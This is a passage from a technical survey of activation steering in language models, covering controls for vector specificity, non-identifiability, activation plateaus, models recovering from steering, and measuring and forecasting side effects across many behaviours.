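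Vectors for other concepts are useful comparisons too. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) requires a vector for Paris to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, a vector for Tokyo to do the opposite, and random vectors to do neither. In five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, 71% to 100% of the 24 concepts tested met this standard.

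Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe a case where comparing against random vectors alone would have been misleading. They steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. They measured each effect as a share of the gain from copying in a correct prompt's activations at every remaining layer.

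| Vector, all of equal length within a model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for the task | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Random vector | At most 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Other vectors, including one for a different task | At most 0.09 | 0.61 to 0.67 |

Both steering vectors look specific to their task when compared only with a random vector. In Qwen, however, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so the effect wasn't limited to one task's direction. The steering vectors were 26 times as long as the typical difference between a correct prompt and a scrambled one in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen. Shih and colleagues don't know what adding such long vectors does in later layers.

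### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that passes all these tests need not be the only one that produces the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never identify a unique steering vector. Their proof uses the small-push approximation from the KL calculation, in which adding cv changes the logits by cJv, with J the matrix of derivatives. If there is a vector n for which Jn = 0, then

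J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect, and so do v + 2n, v + 3n and infinitely many others. For example, if the logits depend only on an activation's first coordinate, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) are interchangeable.

The stated premises are mild. The network must be smooth enough for the approximation, the prompts must vary enough to reveal the concept, and at least some directions must affect the output. But the proof also needs a vector n that has no effect on the output, and the premises don't guarantee that one exists. J has more rows (one for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens) than columns (one for each of a few thousand coordinates), so every direction could have some effect. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and the same n would have to have no effect for all of them. For example, adding a vector parallel to the activation just before the final normalisation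 doesn't change the prediction, but the parallel direction is different for each prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. They used 200 prompts, which could reveal at most 200 directions. The estimate also describes where activations vary, not which directions later layers ignore. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the link between the two.

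The experiments support a weaker claim. Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in two models. Adding a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector changed the trait scores of the generated text by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. However, the perpendicular vectors did affect the models' logits. A perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed them 54% to 105% as much as steering did.

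As evidence of equivalence, the paper reports that adding n to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of equal length did. Much of that difference follows from geometry. Adding n moves the steering vector by the length of v, while replacing v with a nearly perpendicular random vector moves it 1.41 times as far. If logit changes were simply proportional to these distances, the ratio of the first change to the second would be 0.71. In Qwen, it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

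So the two vectors were nearly interchangeable for the trait score, but not for the model's predictions as a whole. SteerCheck contains another example. Luo and colleagues built vectors that had a cosine of only 0.2 with the direction in which the anti-sycophancy score rises fastest. At the same KL budget, these vectors raised the score by 4.27 on average, slightly more than the steering vector's 4.23.

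A successful test can therefore justify calling something *a* vector for honesty, but not *the* honesty direction. The proof doesn't imply that steering vectors are arbitrary, because under its approximation all equivalent vectors share the component that affects the logits and differ only in the component that doesn't. Measuring more of the output further narrows the set of candidate vectors, since two vectors with the same trait score may affect other text differently.

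### Steering a task whose answer can't be decoded

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether a vector works only at layers where the relevant information is readable, using six models and 12 tasks, such as naming capital cities or forming plurals. For each task, he took the average activation on prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average on prompts without them. He then measured how often the resulting vector made a model answer correctly without examples.

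Nadaf decoded the answers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. An answer counted as decoded if its token was among the ten most likely. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model, using a threshold of 10% accuracy for both steering and decoding.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
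|---|---|---|
| Answer decodable at some layer | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not decodable at any layer | 10 | 1 |

For capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a vector added at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the logit lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Nadaf concludes that these vectors work as instructions that later layers carry out, not as answers. This would also explain why they tend to work best in early layers, whereas answers become readable only in late ones. When he decoded the vectors themselves, correct answers made up on average at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens in any model. The tokens that a vector promotes can therefore look meaningless even if the vector works well.

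The gap between steering and decoding is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token prediction, so a model that usually answers correctly should have the answer among its top tokens. Yet even with the capital-city vector in place, the lens found the answer at most 7.8% of the time. A likely reason is that a steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was checked only for one particular token in the next position.

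Nadaf also trained a small neural network to decode the answers, and a control network on shuffled answers. The decoder recovered five of the ten missing cases. When the task was to name an object's colour, the decoder had the right colour in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from. Three of the five cases that remained undecoded were colour tasks. The decoder had almost no room to beat the control on these, so they are poor evidence that the information was absent.

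Decoding and steering also test different things in this experiment. The decoders looked for the answer in an unsteered run, while the vector added information about the task, taken from prompts with worked examples. An answer may not be decodable at layer 4, yet the model may still compute it once a vector specifies the task. So failing to decode an answer at some layer is a poor reason to rule out steering there.

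## Why a small vector can do nothing, or something unintended

For a small enough push, calculus predicts how steering changes a score such as a logit difference. The gradient g lists how fast the score changes with each number in the activation, and adding the vector v at strength c changes the score by about

c (g·v)

With a gradient of (0.3, −0.1), the vector (3, −1) raises the score by 1 per unit of strength. The vector (1, 3) has the same length but doesn't change the score, because it is at right angles to the gradient. According to this linear estimate, doubling the strength doubles the effect, and the effects of two vectors add up. Neither rule is reliable at the strengths that steering usually needs.

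### Where the linear estimate holds

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to activations in GPT-2 and measured the change in prediction loss. A vector's length predicted its effect poorly, and the effect could differ by a factor of up to 1,000 between directions. The gradient estimate predicted the effect better, especially for short vectors and in late layers. A long vector added early passes through many non-linear steps, so its effect can deviate more from a linear response.

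Rounding can erase very small changes to an activation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small disturbances of one token's activation through a model. Doubling a disturbance almost exactly doubled its size in later layers, except when it was too small for 16-bit arithmetic. In that format, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a coordinate of 0.7 leaves it unchanged. The gaps widen for larger numbers. A steering vector of length 1, spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, adds about 0.016 to each, which is too little to change a coordinate with a value of 100.

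### Activation plateaus

Many activations sit on an activation plateau, a region where small changes hardly alter later layers. Within the plateau, the effect on later layers can still be proportional to the size of the added vector, but it grows slowly. Beyond the plateau's edge, it grows steeply.

Suppose rotating an early activation changes a late one by 0.1 per degree up to 20 degrees and by 5 per degree after that. The gradient at the start predicts a change of 3 at 30 degrees, but the actual change is 52. Similarly, rotating by 25 degrees gives a change of 27, while rotating by half as much gives only 1.25, so someone who halves a working vector to be cautious may remove almost all of its effect.

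In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel described plateaus in GPT-2, regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers. Later that year, in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues pushed layer 1 activations, which typically have a norm of about 56, in steps of 0.5 and measured the change after the last layer. This change rose most steeply after an average push of 20.6 towards another real activation, and 26.2 towards a random point drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The plateaus were flatter around real activations than around random points. A first steering vector may therefore push an activation off its plateau, and a second vector that does little alone could then have a large effect.

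Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison between real and random targets. Moving an activation x towards a target t means adding part of t − x, which also removes part of x. For example, moving (10, 0) 30% of the way towards (0, 10) gives (7, 3). Removing part of the original activation by itself has a large effect. When they instead added the difference between two other activations, it hardly mattered whether those activations were real or random. Both kinds still affected predictions more than directions drawn without regard to the covariance of activations.

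Lee and Heimersheim's curves of KL divergence also start flat and then climb. But KL divergence grows with the square of a small push even without a plateau, so a flat start isn't enough to show one. The distance between steered and unsteered activations is a better measure for this, because a proportional response appears as a straight line.

### Rotating an activation towards two concepts

A plateau can end sooner in some directions than in others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where it ends for single concepts and for mixtures of two. Their main experiment used Gemma-2-9B:

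1. Take the last token's activation at layer 2 for each of 30 short web texts.
2. Rotate it towards a chosen direction, keeping its norm the same.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer has moved.
4. Take the median over the 30 texts, and record the smallest angle at which it passes a threshold.
5. Repeat with mixtures of two directions in different proportions.

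The threshold for each pair was half the peak response of the less responsive direction. A single threshold for all directions failed because some directions never reached it and others passed it after a tiny rotation. The recorded angle therefore marks a point on the steep part of the curve, a little beyond the edge of the plateau.

Let the push be the sine of the rotation angle. If x is the part of the push along one direction, divided by the push which that direction needs alone, and y is the same quantity for the other direction, the response reaches the threshold when

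xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

The exponent p measures whether the model is more sensitive to each direction alone than to mixtures of the two. At p = 2, the effect of a push depends only on its total length, once each direction has its own scale. At higher values of p, a push has more effect along one direction than when it is split between the two.

Take two equally sensitive directions and an equal mixture of them. Each direction receives 1/√2 of the push, so a push m times as large as either needs alone reaches the threshold when 2(m/√2)ᵖ = 1. This gives

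m = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

When p is 2, m is 1, so the mixture needs no extra push. For a pair of directions representing wealth and gender, p is 2.4 and m is 1.06, so the mixture needs about 6% more push than either direction alone. If each direction alone needs a rotation of 30 degrees, the mixture needs 32. Even if p were infinite, the mixture would need only 41% more.

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p, with 95% confidence interval |
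|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO, trained to maximise later changes | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Principal component | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |
| Mean difference between randomly paired texts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |

Randomly paired texts are the most informative control, because their vectors come from the same averaging procedure and differ only in having no shared concept. The exponent also stayed near 2 for principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, so high variance doesn't explain the result. As the researchers rotated concept directions towards random ones, the exponent fell towards 2. For the original concept directions, it stayed above 2 in all six models, at later layers, and when the researchers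 added vectors instead of rotating activations.

A 6% difference has little practical importance for two concepts, but the effect could matter more for a vector with small components along many concept directions. If the same formula held for n equally sensitive perpendicular directions, an even mixture would need n^(1/2 − 1/p) times the push that a single direction needs. For 1,000 directions and p = 2.4, that is 1.8 times. This extrapolation goes well beyond the pairs in the experiment, but the effect may be one reason why a random vector often does less than a steering vector of equal length.

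### Why later layers might absorb a push

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a prediction about superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Each active feature slightly disturbs many others. A model that computes with features stored this way has to suppress these disturbances while still responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

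An exponent of 2 isn't enough for such a mechanism, because the response then depends on a quadratic expression with at most as many independent axes as the activation has dimensions, so it can't favour a larger number of features over all other directions. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to them. Vectors built from contrastive pairs may therefore be imperfect versions of directions with a higher exponent. However, the artificial network is very different from a language model, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put little weight on its exact values. In their preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high exponent also turned up some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

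Superposition would also explain some unintended effects. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space, where their directions can't all be at right angles. If the directions lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, a push of 10 along the first moves the activation by 5 along the second and by −5 along the third. Real models have thousands of dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but even a small overlap can matter when the push is strong.

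Plateaus could also be a form of general robustness unrelated to individual features. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers draw activations back into regions that produce coherent text. They moved activations around a circle and measured how quickly the output of several layers changed with the angle. Where it changed slowly, the layers were bringing nearby activations closer together. Real activations lay in separate slow regions, or basins, with a barrier of rapid change between them, while artificial activations with the same mean and covariance usually shared one basin. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is chance.

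On this account, a steering vector works when it moves an activation into another basin, and the strength it needs depends on where the activation starts. Finlayson and colleagues therefore chose a strength for each case that would move the activation into the target basin. When they steered from English to Chinese, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones than a fixed strength. This is evidence for the theory, though any method that adapts the strength to the input might also beat a fixed one.

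Some researchers doubt that models correct errors in order to use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons of MLP blocks. Her reasons include the amount of interference it would cause there and her view that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. The existence of plateaus doesn't settle this disagreement, but someone choosing a steering strength only needs to know where the plateau ends.

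### One vector, four tasks

On the steep part of the curve, pushing harder can also change which behaviour appears. In November 2026, Hewitt used gradient descent to train one vector that steered common language models towards four different tasks, only one at each of four strengths. One task was to write a response with negative sentiment, as scored by an LLM judge. The training raised the probability of the desired answers, while a penalty on the KL divergence limited other changes. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

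A few ordinary neurons are enough to produce both results. Let s be an activation's component along a steering vector, and let ReLU, as before, set negative numbers to zero. The combination

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

is 1 when s is 2, and 0 when s is 1, 3 or anything larger. If it controls a behaviour, that behaviour appears only near a strength of 2. Other neurons with different cut-offs could produce different behaviours at other strengths.

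The sum of two vectors has components a and b along two perpendicular directions. The table shows three neurons that each control a separate behaviour.

| Vectors added | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When both vectors are present, a new behaviour replaces the two original ones. These neurons are invented, and Hewitt's vectors may work by another mechanism. But every MLP block combines directions non-linearly, so the architecture does not rule this out.

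The objection that trained vectors are less natural than others also applies to Hewitt's vectors. If such a vector is an unusual input to the model, its four effects would reveal little about the model's own features.

Hewitt replies that nobody has shown why a difference of means or an autoencoder direction should count as more natural than a trained vector. Averages of activations are also odd objects in high-dimensional spaces, and trained vectors often steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that this may be possible.

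Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support to this reply. The study built steering vectors for 950 concepts with four methods, decomposed them into sparse autoencoder features, and looked for the feature that matched each concept. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no more often than chance. The autoencoders could be at fault, but the result makes it hard to argue that a vector is natural because it matches their features.

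A definition of naturalness could start from the exponent p, though p doesn't cleanly separate trained vectors from others. MELBO vectors also come from gradient descent, and their average exponent was above 2 but lower than that of difference-of-means vectors. Since a high exponent isn't enough to identify a feature, measuring p for Hewitt's vectors could provide evidence that they aren't natural but couldn't establish that they are.

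Hewitt's results refute the strong linear hypothesis only if his vectors count as features. They are compatible with a weak version, in which some concepts behave linearly over some range. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment, for example, one vector made Gemma write about poverty and another made it write about women. Adding both produced a story about a homeless woman, as the linear hypothesis predicts. Whether or not Hewitt's vectors count as features, testing a vector at one strength gives only weak evidence about its effect at another, and two vectors that work separately still need to be tested together.

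### When later layers or later words undo the push

Later blocks can also cancel some or all of a vector's initial effect. If steering adds 4 along some direction and later blocks respond by adding −3, only 1 is left. Researchers call this self-repair, though they mostly use the term for cases where later parts of a model compensate for a part that someone has switched off. Finlayson and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) as earlier evidence of error correction. Their own observations suggest that, in the case of plateaus, the MLP blocks do most of the correcting.

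A model can also recover partway through its written answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering every generated token towards something unrelated. One of them, Llama-3.3-70B, was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and started again with a mostly correct explanation. An LLM judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The vector was still active during the second attempt, which still contained a stray reference to optics.

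McKenzie and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance. They counted a case only if the model openly restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first. This happened in 3.8% of 4,877 steered answers from Llama-3.3-70B and in fewer than 1% from each of the four smaller Llama and Gemma models. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. The measure misses models that return to the subject without saying so, so the low rates don't show that smaller models never recover. The experiment also can't separate the effect of size from that of training or architecture.

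The off-topic text itself seems to trigger most restarts. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama an answer that began off topic, it tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those attempts. The steered model tried 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those attempts. The model can therefore start correcting itself without altered activations, and steering makes recovery harder.

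The recovery after the restart is harder to explain. On-topic words in the context make further on-topic words more likely, even under steering. To measure this effect, McKenzie and colleagues supplied on-topic openings of the same length and let the steered model continue. Relative to a baseline with no opening, the model's text improved 2.1 times as much after its own correction as after a supplied opening. They conclude that the on-topic context explains about half of the recovery. Part of the rest could come from the restart phrase, which marks the earlier text as a mistake and stays in the context.

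Some of the model's internal features also contribute to the restarts. The activity of 26 autoencoder features differed between answers that matched their prompts and answers that didn't. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from roughly 185 answers to 137, while removing random features caused no reduction. Most recoveries still occurred, so these features are at most part of the mechanism.

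McKenzie and colleagues report that recovery peaks at intermediate strengths. This is plausible, since weak steering leaves nothing to correct and very strong steering prevents coherent text. But with only about 226 answers per strength, the peak rate of 1.0% amounts to two or three recoveries, so the peak's location is uncertain. Prompting had a much larger effect. Telling the model to stop and return to the subject if it went off topic raised the recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. A system prompt that asks a model to check its own work could therefore weaken the intended effect of a steering vector.

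Models may also respond to disturbed activations more directly. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes models that could identify which of two copies of a sentence had noise added to its activations. When the noisy copy came second, most models assigned it a higher probability than the clean one, so they weren't simply choosing the less likely text. The paper speculates that they may track how far their activations are from the usual ones.

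### Telling the causes apart

A larger vector can get past a plateau, but it also increases general disruption, so it helps to identify the cause of a failure before changing the strength. The cause of some failures remains unclear. Inputs may move the wrong way because of spurious correlations or poor separation, but *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) mentions a third explanation, that the concept direction varies with context.

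| Observed failure | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The output doesn't change | Rounding or a coding error; a plateau; a direction that later layers ignore | Measure the change right after the steered layer. If there is none, suspect rounding or the code. Otherwise raise the strength alongside random vectors of equal length. An earlier rise than theirs suggests a plateau, and no earlier rise suggests an ignored direction. |
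| The effect fades in later layers | Later blocks cancel the vector; the rest of the stream outgrows it | At each layer, subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one and take the component along the vector. Cancellation shrinks it. If it stays the same while the norm grows, the stream has outgrown it. |
| The answer returns to the original subject | The off-topic text triggers a correction; the vector loses its effect as the answer grows | Give the same off-topic opening to the unsteered model, and an on-topic opening to the steered one. Frequent restarts in the unsteered model point to the text. A steered model that stays on topic from the start points to a weakened vector. |
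| A new behaviour appears at higher strength | The vector has several effects; any push of that size disrupts the model | Add random vectors of equal length. Disruption appears with them too, while an effect of the vector doesn't. |
| Two vectors work separately but not together | The combined push has the wrong length; the model combines them non-linearly | Vary the length of the sum. If no length produces both behaviours, length alone isn't the cause. |
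| Another concept changes as well | The contrastive pairs differ in both concepts; the directions overlap | Rebuild the vector from pairs that keep the other concept fixed. A change that remains suggests overlap. |
| Some inputs move the wrong way | The examples contain an artefact; the concept's direction varies with context | Balance the suspected artefact and rebuild the vector. If the failures remain, build separate vectors for the two groups of inputs and test both on new inputs from each group. |

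## Measuring and forecasting changes in other behaviours

A steering vector for concise answers may also remove explanations, examples and warnings. Finding such side effects requires scoring many behaviours besides the target, on prompts where those behaviours could appear. Ong and colleagues did this for 67 behaviours in three models, then tested whether they could predict the side effects without steering.

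### Building a cross-effect matrix

A cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each scored behaviour. The entry Mᵢⱼ is the average change in the score for behaviour j per unit of strength of the vector for behaviour i. The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, using analogies and fixing code with the smallest possible change. The procedure for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B was:

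1. Build a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 contrastive pairs.
2. Keep the vectors that reliably raise the score for their own behaviour. This left 52, 52 and 47 vectors, but all 67 behaviours stayed in the columns.
3. Take 16 prompts from each of six sets: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
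4. For each vector, find the widest range of strengths at which the text stays coherent.
5. Generate four answers to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range.
6. Have an LLM judge score every answer for all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
7. For each prompt, fit a least-squares slope of score against strength, then average the 96 slopes.
8. Test whether the average differs from zero, and correct for the number of tests.

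The prompts in step 3 let the model show a behaviour without being instructed to. For example, the prompt "Book me a flight" might call for a clarifying question.

The range of strengths differs between vectors, so Ong and colleagues multiply each slope by the width of its range. For example, a slope of 5 over a range 0.04 wide gives a total change of 0.2 points. Strength is measured in units of the typical activation norm at that layer. The ranges extended to at most 0.1 in either direction in the Gemma models but to between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen, so effect sizes can be compared only within a model.

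Each Gemma matrix required 3,432 tests. If steering had no side effects, a p-value threshold of 0.05 would still flag about 170 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most 0.05k/m, and accepts the first k results. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the accepted results at about 5% or less. Gemma-3-4B had 1,124 accepted results, which corresponds to a p-value threshold of about 0.016.

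The scores depend on the judge, Gemma-4-31B. A second judge from another model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored some of the answers, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.93. Agreement with human ratings was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours, and the correlation reached the pass mark of 0.70 that the team had set for only four behaviours. The two judges could therefore interpret a behaviour similarly to each other but differently from people.

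### How common side effects are

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant effect, which is about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over a vector's full range. Smaller effects may be even more common, because the experiment could detect only changes of about 0.1 points or more.

Some side effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for explaining policies raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied between vectors. Steering that model towards initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering it towards detecting harmful intent affected nine.

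The results were fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from two separate halves of the prompts, the entries in the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. A random vector changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation for most of the effects, although the control covered just six entries of the matrix with one sampling seed.

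Many of the side effects follow a single pattern, in which steering makes answers either more elaborate or more terse. At one end, initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase, while punchy copy and minimal answers decrease. At the other end, the changes are reversed. In a matrix with only this pattern, every entry would be a product,

Mᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ is how much vector i increases elaboration and bⱼ is how much elaboration raises the score for behaviour j. If a is 0.5 for one vector and −0.5 for another, and b is 0.8 for example-giving and −0.4 for minimal answers, the first vector changes the two scores by 0.4 and −0.2, and the second by −0.4 and 0.2.

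This pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. That limits the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimensions, to at most 1/0.64², or about 2.4, and the actual ratio is about 2.3. Ong and colleagues also report 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled matrices, but these counts come from a version that puts every scored behaviour on the same scale so that the most changeable behaviours don't dominate.

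The elaboration pattern doesn't seem to arise only from a judge using nearly the same standard for many behaviours. Such a judge should also produce a strong pattern in the scores for unsteered answers, but the strongest pattern there explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variance. The elaboration pattern also remained when the researchers removed the statistical effect of answer length from the scores. However, for 43% to 50% of the significant effects, other patterns accounted for more of the change than elaboration did. Checking whether answers have become longer or shorter is therefore an easy first test, but it will miss many side effects.

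### Asymmetry and the limits of similarity

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had two effects with opposite signs, as in this example. Nearly all of these pairs still had opposite signs when retested, including all 39 in Gemma-3-4B.

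The elaboration pattern alone can't produce such pairs. If it made up the whole matrix, the product of the two effects would be

(aᵢbⱼ)(aⱼbᵢ) = (aᵢbᵢ)(aⱼbⱼ)

The right-hand side is the product of the two vectors' effects on their own behaviours. Both effects are positive for any vectors that passed step 2, so the two side effects would have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, there must be at least one more pattern.

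Researchers often try to predict side effects from the cosine between two steering vectors. No symmetric measure of similarity f can get both signs right for these pairs:

f(vᵢ, vⱼ) = f(vⱼ, vᵢ), so the predictions for Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ are equal.

If Mᵢⱼ > 0 > Mⱼᵢ, at least one prediction has the wrong sign.

On behaviours left out of the fit, ordinary cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. The best result for any similarity measure was 23%, from a whitened cosine in Gemma-3-12B. Whitening rescales the space so that ordinary activations vary about equally in every direction. It helped in both Gemma models but not in Qwen, so choosing the best measure for a new model would require first measuring the side effects one wants to predict. The cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, didn't predict changes in refusal.

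Asymmetry only partly explains the 23% ceiling. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, in which Mᵢⱼ and Mⱼᵢ are equal, and an antisymmetric part, in which one is the negative of the other. The antisymmetric part accounted for 35% to 41% of the sum of the squared entries, and some of that is noise. An ideal symmetric measure could therefore have explained roughly 60%. Cosines between steering vectors also fail to capture most of the symmetric part.

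*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result from a different intervention. It represents each category of behaviour by a small set of directions instead of one vector. Effects between categories were often asymmetric, and the overlap between two sets of directions didn't by itself predict the size of the effect.

### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

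To forecast a side effect, Ong and colleagues treat the steered behaviour and the scored behaviour differently. The steered behaviour i enters through its vector vᵢ. The scored behaviour j enters through a linear probe rⱼ, which estimates the judge's score from an activation four to five layers later. A matrix W connects the two layers. The forecast is the inner product

⟨Wvᵢ, rⱼ⟩

Fitting the probe rⱼ and the matrix W takes 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, while a full cross-effect matrix takes about 128,000 steered answers. The researchers record the activations at both layers for each unsteered answer and have the judge score it. They then fit rⱼ to predict the score from the later activation, and W to predict the later activation from the earlier one. Both fits use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

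Suppose v = (1, 0), r = (0.2, 0.4), and W turns v into (0.5, −1). The dot product of v and r is 0.2, which predicts an increase. The forecast ⟨Wv, r⟩ is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which predicts a decrease, because it includes what the layers in between usually do. Swapping the two behaviours gives ⟨Wvⱼ, rᵢ⟩, which uses a different vector and a different probe, so the forecast for i's effect on j can have the opposite sign from the forecast for j's effect on i.

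The table compares how well several methods ranked the side effects of a vector left out of the fitting. Each score is the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could reliably recognise in unsteered text.

| Method | What it requires | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | A vector for every behaviour | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
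| Whitened cosine | The same, plus unsteered activations | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Vector and probe, without W | Scored unsteered answers | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Forecast with W | Scored unsteered answers | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe applied to the actual change in activations | A steered run | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | A cross-effect matrix | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

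Measurement noise would limit even a perfect method to a correlation between 0.83 and 0.91, and the forecast falls far short of that. On all 67 behaviours, its correlations drop to between 0.22 and 0.30. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, since refitting them to measured side effects raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.70, whereas replacing Wv with the actual change in activations helped clearly only in Gemma-3-12B. Probes trained on ordinary text were fitted to few activations like the steered ones, and they may rely on features that accompany a behaviour without causing it.

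The forecast is better at predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The ordinary cosine got the sign right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time in its own top 10%, and its differences from the forecast were within the margin of error. The forecast's advantage over the cosine is therefore clearer for ranking side effects than for predicting their signs. The forecast also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

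The size of a steering effect is harder to forecast than its sign because it depends mostly on which behaviour is scored. The scored behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in effect size, while the steering vector alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours move under almost any vector. A probe fitted to unsteered text may correctly predict the direction in which steering will move a behaviour, but not how far. The sign depends on the particular combination of vector and behaviour, which the forecast takes into account.

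For this reason, a list of sensitive behaviours finds the largest effects more often than the forecast does. When Ong and colleagues picked five behaviours per vector by their average sensitivity to other vectors, 42% to 54% of the picks were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. The list is therefore the better way to choose which behaviours to check, but it requires a cross-effect matrix for the same model. Without one, the forecast is a reasonable starting point. Either way, checking the behaviours requires steering the model. The 10% of effects that the forecast flagged included only 18% to 23% of the large ones.

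### Tests with fixed targets, and averages that mislead

Other researchers choose a few target behaviours and measure the rest with existing datasets. In *SteeringControl*, a 17-dataset benchmark since renamed SteeringSafety, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steer three primary behaviours (bias, hallucination and harmful generation) and also measure ten secondary behaviours that they never steer, including sycophancy, describing oneself as human, expert-level reasoning and moral judgement.

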